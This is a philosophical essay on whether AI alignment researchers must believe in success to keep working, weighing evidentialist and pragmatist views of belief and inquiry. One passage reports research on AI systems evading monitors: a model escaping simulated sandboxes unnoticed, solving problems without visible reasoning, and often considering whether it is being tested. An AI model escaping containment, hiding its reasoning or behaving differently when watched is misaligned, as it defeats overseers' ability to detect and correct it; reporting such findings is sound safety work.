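# Norms of inquiry and norms of belief in the optimism dilemma of AI alignment research

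## What is the optimism dilemma in alignment research?

AI alignment researchers try to make AI systems reliably do what people intend, including systems that may become far more capable than any person. Many of these researchers seem to need confidence in success to keep working, but the evidence may not justify that much confidence. The optimism dilemma is the choice they then appear to face between believing in success beyond the evidence and losing the motivation to work on the problem.

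The tractability of a problem is how likely a given amount of work is to solve it in the time available. A credence is a degree of confidence in a claim, expressed as a probability. For example, someone might have a credence of 0.2 that researchers will learn to align superhuman AI before anyone builds it. Outright belief is taking a claim to be true without giving it a probability, as most people do with the claim that Paris is in France. Inquiry is trying to answer a question, from taking it up to settling or dropping it.

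Reasons come in two kinds. Evidence is a reason to believe a claim because it bears on whether the claim is true. A practical reason favours something because of its consequences or value, whether or not it bears on what is true. For example, the fact that a cure for a disease would save a million lives is a strong practical reason to look for one, but it isn't evidence that one exists.

### Four claims that conflict

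The dilemma consists of four claims, each of which sounds reasonable alone:

1. Sustained work on alignment requires believing that success is likely.
2. The evidence does not support the belief that success is likely.
3. People should believe only what the evidence supports.
4. The work on alignment should continue.

If the work should continue, and nobody can keep it up without believing in success, then somebody ought to believe in success. But the evidence does not support that belief, so nobody ought to hold it. (Strictly, the argument also assumes that whoever ought to do something ought to have whatever doing it requires. Someone who rejects that assumption still has two demands that no one can meet together.)

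The closest published statement of the problem is a forum post, *MIRI’s “Death with Dignity” in 60 seconds*. It summarises an essay by Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the field's best-known pessimists, who works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). The post starts from the observation that people who see no decent chance of reaching a goal often do nothing, even though they could still do whatever has the best chance. It then lists three ways to avoid this: changing one's psychology, beliefs or goals.

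Ines, a hypothetical researcher, studies how a weaker AI system might supervise a stronger one. She thinks there is a 10 percent chance that anyone will solve alignment in time, and after a run of bad results she finds it hard to go in to work.

She could deceive herself by dwelling on the two experiments that went well and no longer reading the critics, until she feels that the chance is more like 60 percent. Her mood improves, but she also infers from this new belief that a company can probably rely on her method and that the backup plans can wait. According to the summary of Yudkowsky's essay, the main objection to manufactured hope is that beliefs are connected by inference, so an error in one spreads to the others and then to decisions.

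She could quit and take a job in payments software without changing her 10 percent estimate. Her beliefs would still be rational, but the field would lose someone whose work might have mattered.

She could instead deny that she needs to believe in success, keep her estimate at 10 percent and continue working. *fighting without hope*, another forum post, points out that some people already carry on while giving every alignment plan a small chance of success and feeling frustrated or unprepared. These cases refute the first claim as a universal law, but showing that most people could do the same for ten years would require evidence on motivation.

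Yudkowsky's own proposal is to change the researcher's goal from "humanity survives" to raising the log-odds of survival. The log-odds are the logarithm of p/(1 − p), where p is the probability of survival. With base-2 logarithms, going from 1 to 2 percent adds about 1 bit, while going from 50 to 55 percent adds only about 0.3, so a person in a nearly hopeless position can still see progress.

According to the summary, adopting a new goal may lead someone to choose different actions than they would have under the old one. Suppose Ines gives equal credence to a hard world, where the chance of survival is 1 percent, and a middling world, where it is 50 percent. One project would raise the chance from 1 to 2 percent in the hard world and have no effect in the middling one. Another would raise it from 50 to 55 percent in the middling world and have no effect in the hard one. The second project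 raises the overall chance of survival five times as much as the first, but Ines will pick the first if she averages gains in log-odds over the two worlds.

### Three things called optimism

The dilemma is compelling partly because people use "optimism" to mean at least three things: assigning a high probability to things going well, valuing the outcome favourably if it happens, and having energy for the task. These often occur together, but they don't have to.

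Jeffrey Ladish wrote *Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs* as a reply to Yudkowsky, whose framing he found depressing. He compares the alignment researcher to someone losing at the card game *Magic: The Gathering*. A good player works out which cards could still win the game (the "outs") and plans for drawing one of them. The player knows the chance of winning is low but still has plenty of energy. Ladish adds that he enjoys thinking about how good the far future could be and that this gets him up in the morning. His energy comes from how highly he values that future, so it doesn't depend on a high probability of success.

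Optimism can also lead a researcher to quit. Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved*, a 2026 survey of opinion in the field, reports that the researcher Adrià Garriga-Alonso quit an AI safety job in December because he thinks current strategies will be enough and saw "no point" in more speculative alignment work.

If optimism means energy, it is almost a truism that sustained work requires it. But the dilemma arises only if optimism means assigning a high probability to success, and it is much less obvious that sustained work requires that. The two senses may still be linked in practice. One commenter under Ladish's post agreed that people who fully accept that they will probably fail struggle to stay motivated, both individually and in groups. Ladish mentions a leading alignment researcher whose motivation had suffered from Yudkowsky's steady predictions of failure. These are anecdotes,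 though they come from people who know the field well.

### How hard do informed people think alignment is?

The claim that the evidence does not support a belief in success is also open to dispute, and informed people do dispute it.

Jan Leike, who leads the Alignment Science team at Anthropic, argued for optimism in *Alignment is not solved* (January 2026). His main evidence comes from automated auditing, in which an AI agent receives a scenario, such as an imminent shutdown, and tries to elicit misaligned behaviour from the model under test. A separate model then judges the transcript. By this measure, Anthropic's models improved greatly within six months of 2025, and simple changes to training reduced one worrying class of behaviour to roughly zero. Leike had been nervous enough earlier in 2025 to write an internal memo about the danger, but by January 2026 he was more optimistic than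 he had ever been.

He still calls aligning superintelligence an unsolved problem, because present methods depend on people being able to read and understand what a model does. He plans to build a model that is as good at alignment research as people are, while people can still check its work, and then let it take on the harder problem. One reader objected that closely related models will tend to make the same subtle mistakes. Scientists catch many errors because different groups make different mistakes, and a field staffed by copies of one model could lose that protection.

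Others have moved in Leike's direction. According to Transformer, David Dalrymple, a programme director at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, cut his estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction from 40–50 percent to 5–8 percent, even assuming no further progress on alignment.

At the other pole, *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025) sets out MIRI's view that if researchers build superintelligence with anything like current understanding and methods, the expected outcome is human extinction. Yudkowsky repeated in an August 2026 debate that aligning superintelligence is more or less beyond current human institutions. His opponent, Geoffrey Irving, chief scientist of the research organisation Resolution, signalled strong disagreement (gustaf, *Transcript*, 2026).

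Many people hold views between optimism and pessimism. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic, writing as evhub in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025), thinks current models are pretty well aligned but is still very worried about later ones. Paul Christiano, head of the Alignment Research Center, thinks no single current approach has more than a 50 percent chance of letting people control superintelligence, as Patel reports in *Paul Christiano* (2026). The chance that at least one approach works could still be higher than that. If three approaches each had a 40 percent chance, it would be 78 percent if their failures were independent, but only 40 percent if they all succeeded or failed together.

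These figures concern different questions. Dalrymple's number is about extinction, and Christiano's remark is about single approaches. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has given a 25 percent chance of things going "really, really badly", which could cover much more than failed alignment. None is a direct estimate of whether researchers will solve alignment in time.

The newest evidence comes from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, and most of it is discouraging. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), published on 2 December, is about using one AI system to review another's actions and written reasoning and stop it before it does harm. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) found in the technical report behind it, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, that many of the properties that make such monitoring possible are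 weakening, some faster than the researchers had expected.

*AI学会“心算”还能躲监控* (2026), a Chinese news article from 凤凰网科技, reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, without writing down any working. The limit for previously tested models was about 6 minutes. It also reports that AISI had models try to break out of simulated sandboxes, which are closed environments that restrict what a model can reach, while a monitor watched only their actions. In the weakest sandbox, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 escaped without raising an alarm in 45 percent of its attempts, compared with less than 15 percent for earlier models.

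The 45 percent figure comes from a pre-release version that AISI tested with its safeguards switched off. It excludes the runs in which the model refused to try, which made up 64 percent of all its runs. If refusals were about as common in the weakest sandbox as elsewhere, the model escaped unnoticed in roughly 16 percent of runs there. The monitor also caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complicated actions. AISI still considers monitoring useful, but it sees no sign that the trend will reverse by itself.

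This is consistent with Leike's view, since a model can behave better and still be harder to monitor, but it weakens the kind of evidence he relies on. In 96 percent of runs of one pre-release test, Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, and a model that suspects a test may behave better than it otherwise would. Leike judged that such awareness had only a minor effect on Anthropic's results in late 2025. It is less clear whether the same is true of models a year newer.

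A careful reader of this evidence could have a credence in success well above or well below one half. The dilemma arises for Ines and anyone else whose honest estimate is too low to count as believing in success. Someone with a credence of 0.9 does not face it, because they read the evidence as supporting that belief.

### The separation view

One answer for such people starts by distinguishing two questions. Ines works on the question "How can AI be aligned?", and an answer would be a method, or perhaps a proof that no method exists. "How likely is that to be achieved in time?" is a question for a forecaster, who would answer with a probability. Ines can spend a week on the first question without forming a new opinion about the second.

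The separation view holds that different reasons govern the two. It comes to three theses:

1. Practical reasons may direct work on how AI can be aligned, including whether to take the question up, which approach to try and how long to stay with it.
2. Only evidence may set a person's credence about whether researchers will succeed in time.
3. That credence may inform the choice of work, but the usefulness of the work may not raise the credence.

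If Ines learns that her approach has a 1 percent chance of success, rather than the 10 percent she had thought, she may well switch to another. But she should not conclude that the approach has a good chance because so much depends on it, or because the team would be happier if it did.

Effort complicates the last thesis a little. If 200 capable people join the field, the chance of success probably goes up, and Ines should raise her credence accordingly. Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at Redwood Research, has written, as quoted in Transformer, that the risk seems to him "very elastic to how much people try". But Ines should raise her credence because the extra work is evidence about what will happen, and the fact that the work would be valuable gives her no further reason to raise it.

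On this view, the first of the four claims is false as a claim about what makes work reasonable, because the size of the stakes can justify working on something that will probably fail. It is harder to dismiss as a claim about human psychology, because Ines may be convinced that she has good reason to go to work on Monday and still not go.

Nobody seems to have published the three theses together as an answer for alignment researchers, though several people have published parts of it. Ladish comes closest. *Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs* holds that hope is compatible with long odds, and that a researcher may reasonably work on one step that any successful plan would need, even while thinking it quite unlikely that the other steps will come together in time. It also quotes with approval Yudkowsky's demand that people go on living mentally in the world they think is real,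 however sad it is. But Ladish offers this as a frame of mind and does not explain why importance should count towards what to work on and not towards what to believe. Commenters also warned that an alignment researcher, unlike a card player who knows which cards are left in the deck, can easily mistake a comforting guess for a real chance.

*Why I support prosaic alignment* (Halberstadt, 2026) is a more recent example. Prosaic alignment means aligning current kinds of AI systems with current kinds of methods. Halberstadt doubts that it will extend to a superintelligence that has improved itself many times, but still ranks it among the most important things to work on. This is only partly a case of working without belief in success, because Halberstadt expects the work to be useful. It could keep AI systems safe enough for long enough that one of them solves the harder problem.

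The philosophical ideas behind the separation view come largely from writers who do not discuss AI. Philosophers call norms about how to inquire "zetetic" and norms traditionally applied to belief "epistemic." Jane Friedman argues against separating the two, although her work on inquiry is the natural place to look for support.

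## Why would practical reasons count for inquiry but not for belief?

On the separation view, the high stakes can be a good reason for Ines to work on alignment, but the fact that optimism would help her work can't be a good reason for her to be optimistic. Both are practical reasons, so anyone who holds this view needs to explain why only the first counts.

The debate over whether the benefits of a belief can be reasons to hold it long predates alignment research. Evidentialists hold that only considerations bearing on whether a claim is true can be reasons to believe it, while pragmatists also accept practical considerations. Evidentialism was the clear majority view until recently, but *An Application of the Erotetic View* (Logins 2022) describes the debate as a stalemate in which both sides think common sense supports them.

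### What a belief can rest on

An athlete has overwhelming evidence that she will do badly in a race, so she believes she will, and the belief makes her run worse. Her belief still seems rational, although an action that predictably made her run worse would not. Thomas Kelly (2002), in *The Rationality of Belief and Some Other Propositional Attitudes*, explains the difference with an argument from two premises:

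1. A consideration can make a belief or an action rational only if the person holds the belief, or performs the action, for that reason.
2. Nobody can hold a belief for the reason that holding it would be beneficial.

If both are true, the benefits of a belief cannot make it rational.

The first premise is fairly easy to accept. Someone may have excellent evidence that today will be a bad day, but believe it only because they have a gloomy temperament. That belief isn't rational, because it isn't based on the evidence.

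Kelly defends the premise about benefits by asking what would make a person give up a belief. An agnostic decides that she would be better off believing in God, so she attends services and spends time with believers until she sincerely believes. Then a despot who persecutes believers takes power. Her belief now puts her in danger, but she will typically go on believing. If the despot had arrived while she was still trying to acquire the belief, she would have stopped trying, because her efforts, unlike the belief itself, were based on the benefits of believing.

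Suppose Ines spends six months persuading herself that alignment has a 60 percent chance of success, because she would work better if she thought so. If she then left for the job in payments software, where optimism about alignment does nothing for her, her estimate would not drop back to 10 percent the day she resigned. But if governments imposed an enforceable ban on superhuman AI, she might well abandon her research on supervising it that week. She was doing the research because it was important, so its importance could make it rational.

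Wishful thinking looks like a counterexample, since people seem to believe things because they want to. Kelly replies that a wishful thinker believes something because things would be better if it were *true*, which is different from believing it because *believing* it would make things better.

Kelly claims only that his argument shifts the burden of proof to the pragmatists. He has no analysis of what it is for a belief to be based on a reason, and no confident explanation of why beliefs can't be based on the benefits of holding them. He hypothesizes that this limit is part of what makes a state a belief and not an action.

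If the argument works, it also covers beliefs whose benefits are scientific. The historian Gerald Holton argued that great scientists sometimes must keep believing a favoured theory despite strong contrary evidence, and that this is rational. Kelly answers that if science needs such beliefs, it sometimes advances through irrational ones, just as an athlete may win through irrational confidence. So Ines can't defend her 60 percent by pointing out that it helps alignment research.

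### What practical reasons may still do

Kelly lets practical reasons heavily influence inquiry. Suppose a worried parent who can't sleep calls to check that a child has arrived safely. The parent's wish for peace of mind explains the call, but the news they hear supports the belief. Similarly, someone whose beliefs always fit the evidence perfectly could choose which questions to investigate by asking which beliefs would be good to have.

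David Thorstad (2022), in *There are no epistemic norms of inquiry*, illustrates Kelly's position with the example of heaven. A desire to go there can lead someone to gather evidence about God, but they can't base their belief in God on that desire. On this account, intellectual rationality is a hybrid virtue. It includes both believing what the evidence supports and inquiring sensibly, which depends partly on how important a question is and how much effort it would take. In an example from Kelly's later work, a stranger at a cinema offers to reveal the ending of the film. Most people refuse, even though the evidence would take no effort to get, and nothing seems wrong with that.

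Kelly also thinks that practical reasons can justify *supposing* something. If an unlikely event would be disastrous without preparation, people may rationally plan on the supposition that it will happen. Ines can likewise suppose that her method will work when she designs her next experiment, because if the method can't work, her choice of experiment hardly matters. But she should drop the supposition when someone asks whether the company needs a backup plan.

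### "Should I believe it?" and "Should I investigate it?"

Nishi Shah's argument for evidentialism, which Thorstad also examines, starts from how people deliberate. It has two main premises:

1. The deliberative constraint: a consideration is a reason for someone to do or believe something only if it can move them towards it by serving as a premise in their deliberation about it.
2. Transparency: the question whether to believe a claim "inevitably gives way to the factual question" whether the claim is true.

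Only evidence helps to answer the factual question, so only evidence can move someone in the required way and therefore be a reason for belief.

When Ines asks herself, "Should I believe that researchers will solve alignment in time?", she finds herself asking, "Will they?" The fact that she would sleep better if she believed it doesn't help her answer the second question. Shah's premise is about outright belief, but it extends naturally to credences, where "How confident should I be?" gives way to "How likely is it?"

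The question "Should I investigate how AI can be aligned?" doesn't give way to "How can AI be aligned?" If it did, Ines would have to answer her research question before deciding whether to work on it. As Thorstad points out, someone who doesn't yet know the answer decides whether to inquire by considering the importance of the question, the resources needed to answer it, the other inquiries open to them and the evidence they already have. Tractability is one of several considerations in this decision, which is how credence can inform the choice of work on the separation view.

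Shah gives the example of a husband whose wife is unfaithful. The husband says that believing she is faithful would raise his spirits and that this is a reason to believe it, though he admits that it isn't evidence. Shah thinks we would doubt whether the husband understood what a reason for belief is.

The weak point in Shah's argument is the deliberative constraint. Logins imagines a woman in a burning building who doesn't know it is on fire. The fact that the building is on fire *and she doesn't know it* seems to count in favour of her checking that she is safe. But she could never use that fact as a premise, because once she learned of the fire, it would no longer be true that she didn't know. If some reasons can't be used in deliberation, the benefits of optimism might be among them.

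This example is less of a problem for Kelly's argument than for Shah's. The unnoticed fire may be a reason for the woman to check, but it can't make her checking rational, because she can't check for that reason. Similarly, the benefits of optimism may be a reason for Ines to be optimistic without making her optimism rational.

### Reasons to bring a belief about

Believing something can have real benefits, and evidentialists need to account for them. Many use what Thorstad calls the relocation strategy, which treats the benefits as reasons to *get oneself to believe* something rather than as reasons to believe it. Other writers say that benefits are the "wrong kind" of reason for belief. If a demon threatens to hurt you unless you admire it, you have a reason to make yourself admire it, but the threat doesn't make it admirable.

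Thorstad adds that people usually get themselves to have accurate beliefs by inquiring. Someone who wants a comfortable retirement has a reason to get accurate beliefs about pensions, which they can do by reading books and talking to a financial planner. So many of the practical reasons that evidentialists don't count as reasons for belief are instead reasons for inquiry, as the separation view holds.

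Relocation doesn't prove evidentialism by itself. A pragmatist can ask why a reason to bring a belief about isn't also a reason for the belief. Replying that people can only bring beliefs about indirectly isn't enough. As Kelly says, parents can only ensure that a young child will one day attend a good university indirectly, by saving and helping with schoolwork for years, but the benefit to the child still makes doing so rational. If Kelly is right, belief is different because the finished belief won't be based on its benefits. Relocation therefore depends on his earlier argument.

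It also has an awkward consequence for the separation view. If the benefits of optimism are reasons to make oneself optimistic, they are reasons for Ines to stop reading the critics and dwell on her two good experiments. Kelly accepts that it can be rational to cause oneself to hold an irrational belief. But Bernard Williams, in an example that Logins quotes, describes a father who has very strong evidence that his son drowned at sea and considers asking a hypnotist to make him believe that the son is alive. Williams calls this kind of project deeply irrational, even for someone who finds the truth unbearable.

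Without something like Williams's view, evidentialism implies only that Ines's inflated credence would be irrational. To show that she shouldn't acquire it, a defender of the separation view has to point to its harmful effects, such as the bad advice she might give about backup plans.

Some ways of acquiring a welcome belief involve no deception. Kelly borrows a case from Richard Feldman in which someone can win money by believing that the lights in their office are on, so they switch them on. If Ines wants to be more confident about alignment, she can try to make it more likely to succeed.

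### Does inquiry have epistemic norms of its own?

Thorstad goes further than Kelly and argues for what he calls epistemic nihilism about inquiry. On this view, there is no special epistemic sense in which anyone ought to open or close an inquiry, or in which an inquiry is rational or justified. How someone ought to inquire depends instead on everything at stake.

Thorstad takes the arguments that led philosophers to think belief has its own norms and tests whether they also work for inquiry. One argument starts from the claim that there are no practical reasons for belief. The same claim about inquiry would be false, because people obviously inquire for practical reasons, as when they check the weather before a picnic.

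Another argument starts from how people talk. If a mother has strong evidence that her son committed a crime, people will call her belief in his guilt justified, however much it hurts her. Their use of "justified" depends on the evidence. But if someone reading a stimulating philosophy book sees smoke outside the window, people will say that the reader ought to investigate, even if the book would teach them more. People will also say that a detective may go home to her family in the evening, although she could have gathered more evidence by staying. Their use of "ought" and "may" in these cases depends on the overall balance of reasons. Thorstad relies on imagined cases and not on surveys, though few people seem likely to say they would keep reading.

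Philosophers have also wanted a purely epistemic notion of justification to help explain what knowledge is. Even if a belief in God is true and would get the believer into heaven, that reward doesn't bring the belief any closer to being knowledge. An inquiry can't be knowledge, so this reason for excluding practical benefits doesn't apply to inquiries.

Suppose Ines can either work on an elegant puzzle about small models, which would teach her a lot, or do a dull check on whether a monitor already in use misses certain attacks. If the check matters more overall, Thorstad holds that she ought to do it and that there is no separate epistemic "ought" in favor of the puzzle.

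Thorstad's claim is narrower than it sounds. He accepts that some norms about how to inquire are true and important, and that epistemologists should study them. He agrees that the knowledge an inquiry would bring is a reason to undertake it. He also allows that failing to look for evidence might make a belief unjustified, and he takes no position on whether belief has purely epistemic norms.

Because of that last point, his paper supports only the part of the separation view that concerns work. Someone could be a nihilist about inquiry and a pragmatist about belief. The separation view also needs less than nihilism. It is enough that practical reasons count in choosing what to work on, whether or not other norms apply as well. (Friedman goes the other way and counts all norms of inquiry as epistemic.)

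### Standards inside an inquiry

Thorstad's book *Inquiry under Bounds* (2024) develops this into a theory for people with limited time, memory and attention. In this theory, people inquire rationally if they inquire in the way that is best given their evidence and limitations, and do so in response to the reasons for it.

In a symposium on the book on the website Syndicate, Jeremy Shipley explains how belief can be exempt from a theory that otherwise judges everything by its results. Blaming an innocent person to calm a mob might have good results, but blame is only fitting for the guilty. Similarly, belief is supposed to match the world, so it is only fitting for claims that the evidence supports.

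Alexandra Peláez makes the reply that matters most for the separation view. She accepts that someone may have practical reasons to start or abandon an inquiry, but argues that other standards apply while it is under way. Looking into a conspiracy theory may be a waste of time, but a person can still do it well or badly, depending on whether they use reliable sources and weigh the counterevidence. A shopper who starts comparing scissors while trying to choose a cereal has also gone wrong, and not only by wasting time.

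Thorstad answers that an activity can have internal standards that are not epistemic and do not determine what anyone rationally ought to do. Choosing a cereal, for example, is a practical inquiry with a standard of relevance. This reply may be enough to defend his nihilism.

But the separation view still needs a limit of the kind Peláez describes. Ines's hopes for her method may be a good reason to run another experiment, but they are no reason to count an ambiguous result as a success. Kelly makes much the same distinction in a footnote, between the motive for an investigation and its character. An investigation can be honest even if the investigator badly wants a particular result.

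Another contributor, Z Quanbeck, objects that Thorstad's standard is too demanding. It would make almost everyone irrational, including people who read celebrity gossip, because hardly anyone pursues the best inquiry available to them. A separate epistemic standard would let us say that a careful inquiry into a minor question is rational in one important sense. Thorstad replies that adding a standard also adds demands. An epistemic standard might require everyone to do as the philosopher Derek Parfit did, eating cold meals and reading philosophy while brushing their teeth.

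### The pragmatist objection

Susanna Rinard holds that the same kinds of reasons apply to belief and action, a view she calls Equal Treatment. On this view, the benefits of optimism would count in favour of believing in success just as the benefits of exercise count in favour of exercising. Logins quotes her example of a patient with a potentially fatal illness, who has about a 20 percent chance of recovery if they believe they will survive and about a 5 percent chance if they don't. Rinard thinks this is a good reason for the patient to believe they will survive.

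The patient's belief in survival creates some evidence for itself, but only enough to support a credence of 20 percent, and the patient has to believe in survival outright. So evidentialists can't avoid the problem by saying that the belief creates its own evidence. Similarly, if optimism raised the chance of solving alignment from 10 to 12 percent, the evidence would then support a credence of 12 percent, not 60.

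Rinard also argues that people usually look to the evidence when deciding what to believe because true beliefs are useful, so following the evidence normally benefits them. Logins doubts that this explains the cases evidentialists care about. The husband in Shah's example stands to gain from a belief that goes against the evidence, and he still seems confused.

Rinard accepts that, with the right incentives, Equal Treatment would make it rational to believe a contradiction, and says that any discomfort at this is a symptom of evidentialist thinking. Her position is consistent, but many people will find it unappealing. Evidentialists also face an uncomfortable consequence, since they must call a belief irrational even when it would quadruple a patient's chance of living. They can soften this by adding that the patient has an excellent reason to bring about the belief.

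Logins proposes one position in between, on which a reason can be either part of the explanation of why someone ought to believe something or a premise they could use in reasoning towards it. On this account, benefits can be reasons only in the explanatory sense. So it might be true that Ines ought to be more optimistic because it would help her, but she couldn't become more optimistic by reasoning from that fact.

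In *Reasons and Belief*, Fogal argues that practical and evidential reasons for belief are both genuine but usually don't combine. Suppose a demon will torture your family unless you believe that 2 + 2 = 5. The threat is a reason to be in one particular state, full belief. Now suppose a leading mathematician announces a proof that 2 + 2 = 5 as an April Fools' joke. For someone who doesn't realize it's a joke, the announcement is a reason to become somewhat more confident, by an amount that depends on the strength of the evidence. If a failed experiment supports lowering Ines's confidence from 10 to 8 percent, but 60 percent would be best for her morale, there is no sensible way to average the two.

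Shipley suggests a milder role for practical reasons, in which they help determine how much evidence outright belief requires. This wouldn't help Ines much, because high stakes usually raise that requirement, and even a lower one would leave her credence at 10 percent.

### If the pragmatist is right

If Rinard is right, practical reasons may still direct Ines's research, since pragmatists don't object to that. But the rule that only evidence may set her credence would become a policy she should follow only as long as it has good results.

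Suppose Ines's research is worth 6 units a year when she is discouraged and 10 when she is energetic. Believing in a 60 percent chance of success would make her energetic, but it might also lead her to advise the company to drop a backup plan worth 20 units. If there is a 25 percent chance that she gives this advice and the company follows it, the expected loss is 5 units, which is more than the 4 she gains, so she should keep her honest estimate. If the chance is only 10 percent, the expected loss is 2 units and a pragmatist should favour the inflated belief. The expected loss equals the gain at 20 percent.

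The result depends on Ines's job. A junior researcher whose estimate influences nobody else's decisions has little to lose from optimism, while the person who decides whether to release a model could do great harm by being optimistic. An evidentialist would hold both to the same standard of belief.

It also depends on whether Ines can get the energy in some other way. If she can be energetic at 10 percent, she gains the 4 units with no risk to the backup plan, and both pragmatists and evidentialists should prefer that. Shipley makes the same point about a baseball player who would hit better if he believed he was about to hit a home run, since it would be better still for him to have the swagger without the delusion.

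This may be possible. Fogal draws on work by the philosopher and cognitive scientist Soter, who argues that people can stop a belief from having its usual effects on attention, planning and action, much as they can with fear. They can do this directly and for practical reasons, without changing the belief. For example, Ines might refuse to dwell on her 10 percent while designing an experiment. Brief control of this kind is common, as when someone reasons hypothetically, but Soter thinks sustained and comprehensive control is not.

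## Does Friedman's theory of inquiry support the separation?

Much of the current debate about norms of inquiry responds to Jane Friedman, a philosopher at New York University who wants epistemology to cover all of inquiry, from initial curiosity to final answer. Her account of how people choose questions to work on fits the separation view well. But she also thinks norms of inquiry and norms of belief form a single domain, and that taking inquiry seriously should change what philosophers say about belief. If the needs of inquiry can change what someone ought to believe, the needs of alignment research might justify some optimism.

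### From opening a question to settling it

In *Zetetic Epistemology*, Friedman (2020) describes a walk along a waterfront. She wonders why so many boats have names beginning with "S.S.", but she is busy with her walk and doesn't try to find out. A week later she wins a boat in a contest and has to name it, so she looks up the answer. She learns that the letters stand for "steam screw", a kind of steamship, and decides not to use them because her boat is a canoe.

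Friedman marks three points on the timeline of an inquiry like this. At point A the inquirer opens the question by becoming curious about it. At point B she starts trying to answer it. At point C she settles it, which she can do by coming to believe a complete answer, even a false one. Many inquiries take a different course, because people get bored, die or come across the answer by accident. Epistemologists have mostly written about point C, asking whether the evidence was good enough and whether the resulting belief counts as knowledge.

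Everyone is curious about far more questions than they can investigate, so there is a bottleneck at point B. Friedman lists several factors that bear on which questions should get through: how curious the person is, how much they need to know, how valuable an answer and the investigation itself would be, how likely the investigation is to produce an answer, and how hard it would be. The person's beliefs about each of these factors also matter. She gives no formula for combining them.

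Value and likelihood are both on the list, and neither can rule out a question by itself. Suppose Ines is curious about how a weak AI system might supervise a stronger one and about why octopuses change colour in their sleep. She is more likely to find an answer about octopuses, since a library may have one. But an answer about supervision would be so much more valuable that she can reasonably work on that instead. Her choice depends partly on how likely she thinks she is to find an answer, which gives her a reason to keep that estimate accurate. If she talked herself into raising it from 10 percent to 60, she might spend years on a method she would otherwise have dropped.

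Friedman is more cautious about point A. She finds it plausible at first glance that someone could have a purely practical reason to open a question, but suspects the truth is more complicated. In a note, she distinguishes reasons to look for evidence from reasons to be curious. If her mother really wanted her to look for evidence on some matter, that might well be a reason to look, but it isn't clear that it would be a reason to be curious.

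On the separation view, practical reasons determine whether someone should take up a question, and Friedman's distinction suggests reading this as a claim about point B. The importance of AI supervision is a good reason for Ines to spend Monday working on it, whether or not it is also a reason to find the subject fascinating. But she still needs some interest in the answer, because on Friedman's account people who actively inquire want to know the answer. Someone who ran the experiments for the salary and didn't care how they came out would only appear to be inquiring.

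### Does an inquirer have to expect success?

Friedman thinks that having a question open involves suspending judgment about it, and that nobody should have a question open while believing a complete answer to it. If Ines came to believe outright that no method of aligning AI exists, she would have settled the question "How can AI be aligned?" and should stop asking it. But she can leave it open while thinking there is only a 10 percent chance that anyone will answer it in time.

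This counts against the first claim in the optimism dilemma, that sustained work requires believing success is likely. Friedman's description of an inquirer doesn't include that belief. She does ask whether anyone should be curious about a question they *know* they will never be able to answer, but Ines doesn't know that about her question. We can't tell from Friedman's theory whether Ines will have the energy to keep inquiring for ten years.

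Optimism might still be required before inquiry can begin. According to Arianna Falbo's survey of the field, *The Zetetic*, Christopher Willard-Kyle holds that people shouldn't inquire into a question unless they know it has a true answer. This would explain what is wrong with investigating why triangles have eight sides. If the question "How can AI be aligned?" presupposes that AI can be aligned, Ines would have to know that it can be before she could properly start.

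She can avoid this by asking *whether* AI can be aligned and, if so, how. A proof that no method exists would then be a true answer, and she can be sure that the question has a true answer without being at all confident that the answer is welcome.

### The window count

In *The Epistemic and the Zetetic* (2020), Friedman argues that good inquiry conflicts with a norm of belief that almost every epistemologist accepts. She starts from her Zetetic Instrumental Principle (ZIP): someone who wants to figure out the answer to a question ought to take the necessary means to figuring it out.

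Suppose she is in the window business and needs to know how many windows the Chrysler Building has. She stands outside Grand Central Station and counts them, which takes an hour of concentration. During that hour she could learn many other things by watching the passers-by, working out what time it is in Shanghai or calculating whether she has jogged more than ten thousand miles in her life. If she had just seen someone walking a dog, she could spend the hour concluding that the person was not walking a peacock, not walking a polar bear, and so on. To get the count right, she has to ignore nearly all of this.

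The norm of belief that causes trouble is a permission: anyone who has excellent evidence for a claim may form the belief that it is true. The conflict arises as follows:

1. By ZIP, Friedman ought to concentrate on counting for the hour.
2. She can't do that and also form a stream of unrelated beliefs.
3. If someone ought to do one thing, they may not do anything that would prevent it.
4. So she may not form the unrelated beliefs.
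5. But she has excellent evidence for them, so by the permission she may form them.

She doesn't break any rule by counting, because a permission to form beliefs doesn't oblige her to form them. But if ZIP and the permission are norms of the same kind, they contradict each other. Many epistemologists also accept a stronger norm, that people *ought* to believe whatever they have excellent evidence for. If they are right, she breaks a rule whether or not she counts.

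The example is ordinary. A diner adding up a share of the bill has to ignore the conversation at the next table, and a detective taking a statement has to ignore passing cars. Friedman limits her argument to fairly urgent inquiries, which leave no time to learn other things first. She also allows that other considerations can override the norms of inquiry. For example, if the window factory called to report a welding accident, perhaps she should stop counting.

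### Friedman's case against separate domains

Friedman considers several responses to the problem and thinks they all have significant drawbacks. One response is to accept that epistemic norms contradict each other, but she finds it hard to see how they could then be genuine norms.

Another option is to weaken ZIP, so that people ought either to take the necessary means to an answer or to stop wanting it. Someone who gets distracted while counting windows could then comply by losing interest in how many there are. Friedman thinks this helps little, because some people need to know the answer and can't avoid the requirement by changing what they want.

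A third way to resolve the conflict is to put ZIP and the permission in separate domains, one practical and one epistemic. The window count would then be an ordinary conflict between the two, like having to choose between catching a flight and finishing a good book. Friedman expects this view to tempt many readers, and she gives several arguments against it.

ZIP is about taking means to an end, but that doesn't show that it is merely practical. Many philosophers think that people should follow their evidence *because* doing so is a means to knowledge, and they don't conclude that following the evidence is merely practical. It is also hard to restrict epistemic norms to norms about fitting beliefs to evidence. Philosophers usually count norms against closed-mindedness as epistemic, although a closed-minded person can still end up with knowledge.

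She also sees no good reason for epistemology to concentrate on the moment when a belief forms. People sometimes learn by accident, as when they smell coffee in the morning, and sometimes by design, as when they go downstairs and knock on a colleague's door to find out whether he is at work. Friedman quotes the nineteenth-century astronomer John Herschel, who thought that observation and experiment differ only in degree. If so, it would be odd for epistemology to cover what people do with evidence that happens to reach them but not how they get the evidence they need.

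Finally, she challenges anyone who wants to separate the two domains to explain why people should follow epistemic norms at all, if those norms aren't meant to help them find things out.

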